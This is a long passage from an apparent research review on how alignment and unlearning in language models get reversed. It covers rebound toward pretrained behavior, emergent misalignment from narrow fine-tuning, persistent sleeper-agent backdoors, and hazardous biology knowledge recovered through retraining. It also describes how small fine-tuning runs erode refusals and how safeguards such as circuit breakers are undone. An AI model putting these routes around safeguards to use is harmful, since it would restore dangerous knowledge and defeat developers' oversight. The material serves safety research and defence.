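In the rebound experiment, Ji and colleagues varied how much alignment training a model received before later training reversed it. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. In one task, the positive examples were favorable film reviews, and the model had to continue a review from its first few tokens. In the other, the positive examples were safe answers to users' questions.

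Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but once negative training began, their scores fell faster and ended up lower than those of models with less positive training. Ji and colleagues attribute the steep early decline to rebound and the later leveling off to resistance, since by then the model is close to its pretrained behavior.

The first drop was faster in larger Qwen models, which ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion weights. It was also faster in versions of TinyLlama, a small model, that were pretrained on more tokens (2, 2.5 or 3 trillion). The pretraining trend also held between 0.1 and 1 trillion tokens.

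These experiments don't test return as defined earlier, because the negative examples directly train the model toward the negative behavior. But the models that started higher ended up lower, which is surprising. If the score alone determined how a model responded to training, a model that started higher would first have to fall to the other model's starting score and then follow the same path down, so it could never get below the other model. The models must therefore differ in something besides their scores.

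The models may differ in what else they have learned. A model trained on 10,000 film reviews has already learned to write them, so when it is then trained on negative reviews, it only has to change the sentiment. A model trained on 1,000 reviews may still have to learn both how to write a review and how to make it negative. This would also explain why Ji and colleagues still found rebound when they put the negative examples first.

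Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer another explanation that needs no pull toward pretraining. Training that raises the probability of one answer has to lower the probability of others, and it tends to take most from the answers the model currently favors. They divide the effect of each training step into a driving force, which comes from the training data, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's current answers. In the simplest case, where training on one token doesn't affect the scores of the others, the rebound force is

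−π₊N₊ + π₋N₋

Here π₊ and π₋ are the probabilities that the model gives a good and a bad answer. N₊ and N₋ measure how narrow each group of answers is by adding up the squares of the probabilities within it. N₊ is 1 if the model has only one good answer and 0.1 if it chooses evenly among ten.

Suppose a model answers well 90% of the time, and its bad answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities. If there is only one good answer, the rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If there are ten equally likely good answers, it is −0.08, about 11 times weaker. When bad answers dominate, the force usually has the opposite sign, so a badly behaved model can rebound toward good behavior. The driving force cancels the rebound force exactly when the training data match the model's own answers, so the rebound force doesn't pull the model back regardless of the data.

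In safety experiments with more and less varied data, Huang, Chen and Dong found results consistent with this prediction. They also found that models that had lost their alignment regained it much faster than they had first learned it. A pull toward pretraining can't explain the faster relearning, because it would oppose alignment both times. Some effect of the first round of alignment must have remained, which suggests that the later training suppressed the alignment rather than removed it.

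### Does the larger dataset always win?

The amount of training behind a behavior does not alone determine whether it survives later fine-tuning. The most persistent backdoor in the sleeper-agent replication came from only 37 million tokens of training, on a model pretrained on trillions. Other backdoors faded and then returned during training on ordinary answers, so those models drifted back toward behavior they had learned recently rather than toward pretraining.

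A defender of elasticity could reply that the later examples didn't contain the trigger and so barely disturbed the backdoor. That is reasonable, but it relies on a lack of training pressure, and the theorem has no term for that. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends elasticity from whole datasets to single examples and reports that some cause more reversion than others. This suggests that it matters which examples the new data contain, as well as how many.

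How well a model retains what it learned also depends on when it saw the data. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models with 135 million weights on about 10 billion tokens of web text, trained them on text about music, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. In one experiment, every model saw the same music data exactly once, but some saw part or all of it during pretraining. Moving some of the music data into pretraining made the models worse at predicting it just before the chemistry stage, but better afterwards.

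Feng and colleagues explain this with a simplified two-layer network, in which the strength of a feature is the product of two weights. If both weights are zero, changing either one alone has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the feature never develops. Music data in pretraining can create features used only for music. Later training on chemistry gives those features no gradient, so they survive. Without early music data, the network has to learn music by altering features also used for chemistry, and chemistry training then overwrites them.

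In this account, early learning lasts because later training doesn't reach it, so nothing needs to pull the network back. The proof is for a linear network, which is far simpler than a language model. But early exposure also helped in models with 1 billion weights, and when the model learned to follow instructions instead of learning about music.

### Losing alignment without going back

Alignment can also fail without the model returning to anything. The February 2026 analysis by Springer and colleagues, which produced the fourth-power law described earlier, starts from a formula for the harm done by a small change in the weights, Δθ:

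harm ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities change when its weights move in each direction. If F is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, moving a distance of 0.1 in the first does 0.5 units of harm, while moving the same distance in the second does 0.00005.

The theory requires three conditions. First, nearly all the sensitivity must lie in a few directions. Second, the new training must begin by moving almost entirely in other directions. These two conditions alone would make alignment look safe, since random directions in a large model barely overlap. Third, the curvature behind the fourth-power law must bend training toward the sensitive directions, which removes this protection.

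Springer and colleagues found evidence for the first condition in real models. If the other two also hold, alignment is robust to most changes to the weights but very vulnerable to a few. Testing with random noise could then make alignment look much more durable than it is.

They also fine-tuned two small chat models on several datasets and had another model rate their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table shows the average ratings for most of the datasets.

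| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of conversations | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.94 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.82 |
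| Openly harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Fine-tuning on a hundred mathematics problems made Qwen almost as harmful as fine-tuning on bad medical advice did, but had little effect on Llama. Two of the LoRA runs left Llama with a harmfulness score of 1.10, slightly below its starting score, although the paper calls the loss of alignment unavoidable and says that all the fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

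Both the theory and elasticity predict that the model will move away from aligned behavior, but only elasticity predicts that it will move toward pretrained behavior. A drop in refusals is consistent with both, because a pretrained model also answers many harmful requests. A better test would compare the fine-tuned model's answers with those of the original pretrained model on a wide range of prompts.

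### A penalty that holds a model in place

Sometimes a model drifts toward a behavior it has never shown before. One example is emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in general. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

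The researchers wanted to see whether a model could learn to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned more generally. Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data didn't work. When they added enough to eliminate the general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. They succeeded by penalizing changes to the model's answers outside medicine, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

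Turner and colleagues then added noise to the narrow and general solutions. If x is the part of the model that fine-tuning produced and y is random noise at right angles to it, the altered version is

x′ = √(1 − ε²)x + εy

When ε is 0.1, this keeps 99.5% of x and adds a tenth of y. At every noise level, the loss on the medical training data rose faster for the narrow solution. This was true for all three kinds of fine-tuning tested: rank-1 LoRA, rank-32 LoRA, and a single vector added to the model's internal activity.

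This tests buffering directly, and the general solution did better. But part of the difference may come from size, because the narrow solutions typically had to be larger to work at their best, and the formula adds more noise to a larger solution if y is scaled to match x.

When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow models became generally misaligned, although the training data still contained only medical advice. They changed because the general solution fit the medical data better, even with smaller weights. Despite the resemblance, this was not a return to an earlier behavior, since neither the narrow models nor the original chat model had been generally misaligned. Pretraining may have made the general solution easy to reach by giving the model a broad concept of bad behavior, though the researchers don't know why such a concept forms.

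Comments on the study suggest a possible reason the general solution fits better. A model that always gives bad advice might give the next bad token a probability of 0.99, for a loss of 0.01. A model that gives bad advice only on medical questions first has to judge whether the question is medical. If it is only 95% sure, the probability falls to about 0.94 and the loss rises to 0.06. The researchers hadn't yet tested this idea.

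A weaker penalty could also produce models that showed no general misalignment, but it had only suppressed the misalignment, which appeared when the researchers scaled up the weights that fine-tuning had added. Applying the full penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually made its misalignment narrow. So the general solution was more stable than the narrow one, but a strong enough training signal could still move the model out of it.

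### Do models become more fixed with age?

Embryos become harder to disturb as they develop, and so do neural networks as they train, at least at first. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied networks partway through training, slightly changed one copy, and then trained both on the same data in the same order. Very early in training, changing a single weight was enough to lead the copies to different solutions. This sensitivity soon faded, and pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than new ones. But for some language models, more pretraining made later fine-tuning less stable.

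Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), a separate team led by a different Springer, found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pretraining can also make what a model has learned easier to damage. They compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens performed better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the longer-trained version was up to 3% worse on an instruction-following test and about 2% worse on several reasoning and knowledge tests. It performed about as well as a version trained on half as many tokens.

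To find out why, they trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions of ordinary web text, and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. In the variance formula from biology, this means the disturbance stayed the same while the slope grew, which is the opposite of canalization increasing with age.

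Their theory uses a network that learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Each new feature improves its predictions but also gives noise something else to disrupt. In a network with d inputs and noise of variance γ² in each weight, learning a feature of strength σ changes the loss after noise by at least

(2dγ² − σ)σ

If d is 100 and γ² is 0.0025, then 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 0.2 therefore raises the loss after noise by at least 0.06, even though it lowers the loss without noise. A network trained for longer has more of these weak features, so the same noise raises its loss more.

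More pretraining doesn't always make models fragile. Springer, Goyal and colleagues didn't find this effect in OLMo-7B with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. Lowering the learning rate during fine-tuning sometimes avoided it, though occasionally the model then learned the new task less well. The amount of training relative to a model's size may matter. OLMo-1B was trained on about 3,000 tokens per weight, OLMo-7B on about 430, and K2-Horizon on only about 45. The largest models may therefore be far from the point at which more pretraining makes them fragile.

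Greater sensitivity could also explain one of the main trends Ji and colleagues reported. TinyLlama, which is about the same size as OLMo-1B, lost its positive behavior faster when it had more pretraining. The elasticity explanation is that more pretraining strengthens the pull toward the pretraining data, but a more sensitive model would also change faster because each negative example would have a larger effect.

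The two explanations make opposite predictions about how the size of the pretraining dataset affects what the model learned from it. According to the elasticity theorem, that learning should change less during later training when the dataset is larger. In the small models that Springer, Goyal and colleagues trained, it changed more when the dataset was larger.

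## Why does unlearned knowledge come back so quickly?

Unlearning trains a model directly against specific knowledge, so if that knowledge survives, a lack of training pressure is probably not the reason. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) compared three methods that each cut a model's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology from 64% to about 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by less than 2 percentage points. But after 200 steps of further training, the models had regained nearly all of their lost accuracy on the biology questions.

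### Three ways to make a model forget

Most methods use two collections of text: a forget set, which contains the unwanted knowledge, and a retain set, which represents everything else. An early approach, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. Developers often add ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage, which gives the gradient-difference loss:

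loss = −(forget-set loss) + α × (retain-set loss)

Here α sets how strongly the training protects other abilities.

Gradient ascent pushes harder as it succeeds, whereas ordinary training slows down. The push on an unwanted token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it grows about tenfold as p falls from 0.9 to near zero. The loss also has no upper limit, so training can keep pushing long after the unwanted answer has disappeared, which can damage other abilities.

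Preference-style methods were a response to this problem. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to prefer one answer to another. Negative preference optimization (NPO) uses only the rejected answer. It divides the probability that the model now gives this answer by the probability that the original model gave it, and makes smaller updates as this ratio falls toward zero.

A third family scrambles the model's internal activity. The best-known example is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives its full objective, which in simpler notation is

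loss = ‖h(x_F) − cu‖² + β‖h(x_R) − h₀(x_R)‖²

h(x) is the model's activity at a chosen layer on text x, and h₀(x) is the original model's activity at the same layer. The texts x_F and x_R come from the forget and retain sets. u is a random vector of length 1, c sets how far to push the activity in the direction of u, and β sets how strongly to protect the retain set.

Suppose the activity consists of two numbers and is (1, 2) for a forget-set text. If u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, the target is (6, 8) and the first term is 5² + 6² = 61. Training reduces this term by moving the activity toward (6, 8), whatever the text is about. The second term is zero as long as the activity for retained text does not change.

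Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, describe the random direction as flooding the model with noise that obscures its access to the knowledge. They also replaced the random direction with one associated with truthful answers. In a 7-billion-weight Mistral model, this lowered accuracy on hazardous knowledge from 55.7% to 25.0% and raised accuracy on one test of truthfulness from 28.2% to 34.1%. The objective specifies only where the activity should go, so the model can satisfy it without losing the facts.

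### Retraining on other facts

If we retrain a model on the facts it was supposed to forget, we can't easily tell whether it remembered them or learned them again. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by splitting the facts into two groups, T and V. They applied unlearning to both groups, retrained the model on T, and tested it on V. They chose facts that give almost no information about one another, so learning T shouldn't teach the model V.

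A model can't work out the date of one event from the date of an unrelated one. So if a model has unlearned a set of dates, and retraining it on some of them also makes it correct about the others, it must have kept the others through the unlearning.

Deeb and Roger define removal strictly. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has truly lost this fact, its weights after unlearning should not be predictably different from what they would have been if the answer were 1949. In symbols,

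I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the weights before unlearning, U is the unlearning procedure, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

They mainly tested Llama 3 8B on three sets of facts from pretraining: the years of historical events, general knowledge in several subjects, and hazardous knowledge. To remove the facts, they used RMU, gradient difference, and training on random wrong answers, and limited the loss of accuracy on retained knowledge to 5%. In each test, they retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. They used plain text for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing.

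For all three methods, retraining brought accuracy on the other facts back to at least 88% of the level that the original model reached after the same retraining. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained knowledge to 25%, retraining still brought back much of the forgotten knowledge about years.

Deeb and Roger checked that the test could find individually hidden facts by building a model that had certainly kept them. They taught it invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, while accuracy on other invented birthdays was 82%. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%. However, the test can still miss hidden knowledge if each fact is hidden in a different place, so failing to recover facts doesn't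 prove they are gone.

### Measuring recovery

A recovery score gives the share of the lost accuracy that comes back:

recovery = (accuracy after relearning − accuracy after unlearning) / (accuracy before unlearning − accuracy after unlearning)

If accuracy is 0.60 before unlearning, 0.28 after it and 0.55 after relearning, the score is 0.27/0.32, or 84%.

Deeb and Roger calculated their 88% differently. They divided the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after retraining, without subtracting the accuracy that remained after unlearning. In this example, if the original model scored 0.60 after retraining, their measure would give 0.55/0.60, or 92%. A model that had lost all of the knowledge and guessed among four answers would still get 0.25/0.60, or 42%.

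Either measure also needs a comparison with a model that was never trained on the data, as in the earlier car-brand example. If that model rises from 0.28 to 0.54 under the same retraining, the unlearned model has hardly any advantage, even though its recovery score is still 84%.

*Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) gives an example with small networks that recognize handwritten digits. A network retrained from scratch without any 3s never identified one correctly. After the researchers refitted only its last layer with 3s included, it identified 95.3% of them. Its other layers had evidently learned features from the other digits that also worked for 3s. Two unlearned networks reached 96.8% and 97.7%, only slightly higher than the retrained network, so their high scores don't show that they failed to forget 3s.

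Another test in the same study separated the networks much better. The researchers used a single linear map to match each network's internal features to the original's, then measured how well the network recognized 3s. The network that had never seen a 3 scored 58.6%, while the unlearned ones scored 84.1% and 93.3%. So the unlearned networks had kept traces of the forgotten digit that the relearning test barely detected.

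Unlearned language models often relearn the removed knowledge faster than models that were never trained on it. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or training to say "I don't know" quickly relearned invented biographies. The paper's own method slowed relearning, but not to the speed of a model retrained without the biographies.

The comparison also changes the interpretation of Deeb and Roger's result for facts learned by fine-tuning. They taught the model random birthdays, unlearned them, and retrained it on some of them. Recovery was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two unlearning methods. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model scored 95%, a recovery rate of 35% would mean an accuracy of 33%, so those two methods may have removed nearly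 all the model's knowledge of the birthdays.

The birthdays also seemed recoverable at first, but the dataset contained duplicate names with different birthdays. With the dataset fixed, unlearning does seem to have removed the information, according to a correction in *the case for unlearning that removes information from llm*. Deeb and Roger suspect that what a model learns in fine-tuning is more superficial and so easier to reverse. They used only one such dataset, but the result is a reason not to test unlearning only on facts that researchers have just taught a model.

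### Sentences with the same shape

Forgotten knowledge can also return after harmless training on unrelated text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* trained every model for the same number of steps and compared their best scores during training. Meaningless Latin filler text revived forgotten Harry Potter trivia about as well as descriptions of Harry Potter did. An earlier benchmark had suggested that the descriptions worked better than unrelated text, but its datasets differed in size, so some models had trained for more steps than others.

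They then separated topic from sentence form, using 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They made a Llama model forget 10 of the authors and tested whether it could still give their full names. One retraining set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test. They measured the resemblance between two texts as

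similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer text)

where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. Turning "born in Lima" into "born in Rome" takes three edits in 12 characters, so the similarity is 0.75. The name questions about other authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the other questions about the same authors.

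Retraining on the name questions consistently revived more of the forgotten names than retraining on the questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the name questions revived some names within a few retraining steps, while the questions about the same authors revived none, even with long retraining. A correct answer had to contain the author's exact full name, which a model could hardly guess, so the unlearned model must have kept the names.

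The researchers found that this happened because unlearning raised the loss on the answers' shared opening words, such as "The full name of the author is", more than on the names. Suppose the original model gives the opening words a probability of 0.9, and the name the same probability once those words are written, so it produces the whole answer 81% of the time. If unlearning lowers these probabilities to 0.0001 and 0.5, the answer almost never appears. Retraining on other authors can restore the opening words to 0.9, and the unlearned name then appears 45% of the time.

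In the unlearned model, the gradients for the name questions about other authors were also much more closely aligned with the gradients for the forgotten answers, so by the overlap formula given earlier, training on either should help with the other. Huang, Chen and Dong explain harmless relearning similarly. They attribute it to text whose training effect overlaps more with answers that contain the knowledge than with answers that don't. Their theory covers knowledge from fine-tuning but not from pretraining.

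Another experiment supports the sentence-form explanation. When the researchers reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning, the model suppressed the names about as much as the surrounding words. After 50 steps of unlearning, retraining on the name questions no longer brought the names back.

Sentence form can't be the whole explanation, because Deeb and Roger's random birthdays also came in a standard form, yet retraining on some of them didn't restore others after two of the three unlearning methods. The two studies used different kinds of unlearning and different question formats, which may account for the different results. Facts from pretraining usually appear in many wordings, so sentence form may matter less for them.

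### Neurons that hide an answer

A network can stop giving an answer either because the neurons that supported it weaken or because others begin to work against it. To tell these apart, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, estimated each neuron's influence on the unwanted answer as

influence = h × ∂P/∂h

where h is the neuron's activity and P is the probability of the answer. A neuron with an activity of 2 and a slope of 0.1 has an influence of +0.2, while one with an activity of 3 and a slope of −0.1 has an influence of −0.3.

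In most of the unlearned models, negative influence grew more than positive influence shrank. Unlearning had left much of the support for the old answer in place and added opposition to it. Suppose the original neurons add 5 to an answer's score and the new opposition subtracts 8. The score is then −3, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) gives the answer a probability of about 5%. If unrelated training shrinks the opposition from 8 to 2, the score rises to +3 and the probability to about 95%, although the model has learned nothing new about the answer.

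Yang and colleagues tested this with facts about celebrities that two models, each with 3 billion weights, had learned in pretraining. They retrained each unlearned model either on 10% of the forgotten facts or on 1,000 harmless instructions with answers. The table shows accuracy on forgotten facts that weren't in the retraining data. It was 0% before retraining in every case.

| Unlearning method | Llama, some forgotten facts | Llama, harmless instructions | Qwen, some forgotten facts | Qwen, harmless instructions |
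|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 16.7% | 52.6% | 63.6% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 33.3% | 27.8% | 23.3% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 15.3% | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.6% | 23.3% | 18.2% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 14.3% | 42.1% | 23.8% |

The lower figures are weak evidence of recovery. Yang and colleagues treat 33% as random guessing on these questions, and more than half of the figures are no higher. Some of the percentages also match fractions such as 13/19 and 7/11, so they may come from very few questions. The clearest recoveries followed gradient ascent, with 68.4% in Llama and, after only harmless instructions, 63.6% in Qwen.

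Yang and colleagues also added a penalty that discouraged new opposition during unlearning. Retraining on some of the forgotten facts then raised accuracy on the others to only 14.8% in Llama and 4.8% in Qwen. This supports the idea that the opposition made the forgetting fragile, though other effects of the penalty could have contributed.

Smaller networks give more direct evidence of this kind of hiding. In *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a small network kept useful information about a feature behind an activation threshold, the level a unit's input must exceed before the unit produces any output. Resetting a single threshold partly exposed the feature. According to the paper, this doesn't establish that language models work the same way. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested 12 methods of making classifiers forget a class and found that most had only suppressed it, since the researchers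 could restore it from the networks' internal features. Methods that directly weakened the relevant weights did better.

Unlearning can also suppress the forgotten text too strongly. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compared unlearned models with a reference model that was never trained on the data. Gradient ascent and NPO made the forgotten text much less likely than it was under the reference model. A model with no training data about a person would have no particular tendency to avoid that person's name, so unusually strong avoidance is a sign that training has added something. Methods that aimed to restore the model's earlier answers came about twice as close to the reference.

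### When forgetting one subject revives another

Developers may need to remove several kinds of knowledge at different times. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make Llama2-7B forget biology, then chemistry, then physics, and tested its knowledge of biology after each stage.

| Stage | Accuracy in biology |
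|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.640 |
| After unlearning biology | 0.363 |
| After also unlearning chemistry | 0.411 |
| After also unlearning physics | 0.447 |

The final recovery score is 0.084/0.277, or about 30%, although none of the later training was meant to teach biology. Wu and colleagues found that the gradients for unlearning biology and chemistry pointed in partly opposite directions in most layers, so a step toward forgetting chemistry partly undid the forgetting of biology. The gradients for biology and physics conflicted more strongly.

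The order of training greatly affected some methods. Wu and colleagues scored each method by how much knowledge of other subjects it preserved minus how much knowledge of the forgotten subjects remained, where 1 is ideal. NPO scored 0.943 and RMU 0.767 when four science subjects were unlearned together, but only 0.172 and 0.104 when they were unlearned one after another. Part of the fall could come from damage to the other subjects rather than recovery of the forgotten ones, because the score combines the two.

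In their test of general knowledge, Deeb and Roger also found that retraining a model on facts from four groups of subjects restored its accuracy on facts from another group. Retraining may therefore undo a general tendency to give wrong or scrambled answers to exam questions, rather than restore knowledge of each subject separately.

### Better forgetting that still doesn't last

The Gauss-Newton study tested whether more precise unlearning would last longer. McKinney and colleagues looked for the change in the weights that raises the loss on the forget set most for a given change in the model's answers elsewhere. Each step is

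new weights = θ + ηG⁻¹g

where θ is the current weights, g is the gradient of the forget-set loss, η is the step size, and G measures how strongly the model's answers on the retain set respond to changes in the weights. It is the same kind of matrix as F in the earlier formula for harm. If the forget-set gradient is equally large in two directions but G is 100 in one and 1 in the other, the method moves 100 times as far in the second.

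This limited the side effects. The method, K-FADE, suppressed hazardous knowledge about as well as RMU and another method, ELM. On 30,000 ordinary instructions, the average change in the model's answers, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 0.029 for K-FADE, 0.053 for RMU and 0.067 for ELM.

However, none of the three methods withstood fine-tuning. McKinney and colleagues retrained the models on general encyclopedia text, on harmless biology papers, or on a small part of the forget set. Even the encyclopedia text restored the RMU and ELM models' original accuracy in hazardous biology. K-FADE was more resistant but remained vulnerable to training on related documents.

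McKinney and colleagues made the models forget again with little computation. They recorded how unlearning had changed each weight and added the same changes to the retrained model's weights. Accuracy fell again, even in models retrained on part of the forget set, and K-FADE's changes worked best. This would help a company that controls its model and offers fine-tuning as a service, but not one that publishes the weights.

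Other unlearning methods can also score well on forgetting without making it last. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that got a near-perfect score from an automatic judge in one test, but reports that it too did worse when the model was retrained on the forgotten data.

Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate how much useful knowledge returns. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* examined the answers behind recovered scores on hazardous knowledge and found that only 40–47% appeared genuine. The others contained contradictory reasoning or broken text. After one unlearning method, scores on general knowledge also rose during retraining, so some of the apparent recovery was a general improvement. A model may regain the ability to pick the right option before it can explain or use the knowledge.

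### Resistance that is really damage

A model can also fail to relearn because it no longer works properly. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compared 12 unlearning methods by how much they changed a model's sensitivity to its weights. For each weight, they squared the gradient of the loss and averaged it over a set of texts. If F is the list of these averages before unlearning and F′ the list afterwards, the change is

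100% × ‖F − F′‖ / ‖F‖

With only two weights, a change from (4, 3) to (4, 2.5) would be 0.5/5, or 10%. They measured this on text about the hazardous subjects, on related text that the model should still understand, and on general text. Then they retrained 11 of the unlearned models by the same amount and measured how much accuracy on the hazardous subjects came back. The table shows five of the methods for Llama-3.1-8B.

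| Method | Change on hazardous text | Change on related text | Change on general text | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSV | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.23% | Less than 0.01 |
| RMU | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | 0.27 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 6.43% | 6.62% | 0.50% | 0.30 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17% | 6.86% | 15.26% | About 0.01 or less |
| LoKU+FILA | 14.21% | 14.41% | 12.20% | About 0.01 or less |

The last column alone isn't enough to judge durability. RSV, gradient ascent and LoKU+FILA look best on it, but RSV had barely changed the model, so it had removed almost nothing that could come back. Gradient ascent had reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions to chance, but it had left the model hardly able to answer questions about anything. Accuracy on related questions had fallen by more than half, and the probability the model assigned to a typical next token in general text had fallen roughly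 a thousandfold.

The recovery score doesn't show whether a model has lost one subject or can no longer read the questions. If accuracy falls from 0.60 to 0.27 and retraining raises it only to 0.28, the score is 3% in either case. Researchers therefore also need to test general ability after retraining. A model that never saw the forgotten data is again a useful comparison, since it should lack the knowledge but still do well on everything else.

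A collapsed model hasn't necessarily lost the knowledge either. Deeb and Roger recovered facts about years even after RMU had reduced accuracy on retained knowledge to 25%. Ataee and Triantafillou retrained their damaged models only modestly, so more retraining might have repaired them and revealed the knowledge. Their results also varied by model. RMU clearly affected the Llama models but had almost no effect on a 32-billion-weight Qwen model.

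### Hidden isn't the same as buffered

Fast recovery fits suppression well, especially when the model recovers forgotten facts that weren't in the retraining data and that it couldn't have guessed. But it doesn't show that the model buffered those facts. Unlearning changed the answers so much that they clearly weren't buffered. The stored knowledge behind them might still have been, but to show this, researchers would have to find the weights that hold a fact, confirm that unlearning moved them, and show that the fact survived intact. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly neurons still supported the old answers, but not how far the weights behind that support had moved.

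A simpler explanation is that unlearning trains against the answer, which a model can change without losing the fact. It can suppress the opening words, use other neurons to counteract the answer, or scramble the activity in one layer. With NPO, the training pressure then fades because the unwanted answer has already become unlikely, so there is little pressure on the knowledge behind it. Gradient ascent keeps applying pressure, but its effects may spread to the rest of the model before it removes the fact.

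Entrenchment probably contributes when the unwanted knowledge overlaps with useful knowledge. In Ataee and Triantafillou's tests, RMU reduced accuracy by 48% on the hazardous questions, but also by 28% on related biology and computer security. A developer who wants to protect those subjects has to stop before removal is complete. Entrenchment explains less well why isolated facts, such as the year of an event, also came back, since little else should depend on them.

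The best biological parallel is cryptic variation, which is genetic variation that has no visible effect until conditions change. Suppose an unlearned model and a model that never saw the data both answer 28% of questions correctly, but after the same retraining on other facts, the unlearned model reaches 55% and the other reaches 30%. The models already differed before retraining, but the difference didn't show in their scores.

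A moving threshold could explain this quick return without any buffering, though, as it could with Waddington's flies. If unlearning works by suppressing an answer, it raises the threshold for giving that answer above what the old knowledge can reach, and retraining lowers it again.

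## Can a behavior be kept from forming, or removed for good?

If early training fixes much of what a model does, preventing a behavior should work better than unlearning, which starts only after the model has learned it. Researchers can test this by intervening at different stages of training. When a removal lasts, the method used also gives a clue to why the behavior had persisted.

### Leaving a subject out of pretraining

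In *Deep Ignorance*, first released in 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. Some models got all the data, while others got a version without documents on dangerous biology.

A language model compiled the filter's list of suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained few or none of these terms and stayed in without further checks. The strict filter removed all the others. A weaker version used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones in the last 50 billion tokens. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

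O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on dangerous text. Before any attack, the two worked about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when the model had to answer without seeing the options.

They then fine-tuned the models on the dangerous biology itself. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the late safeguards did. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores.

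Even so, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' pretraining tokens. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands. They think good training data may be harder to obtain, since the benchmark they used and its companion datasets cost more than $200,000 to make.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also found that filtering withstood retraining better than unlearning did. It used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, in models of up to 1.8 billion weights. Compared with a model that had unlearned medicine through RMU, a model pretrained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as much retraining to match an unfiltered model on medical text, and one pretrained without individual medical tokens needed 13 times as much.

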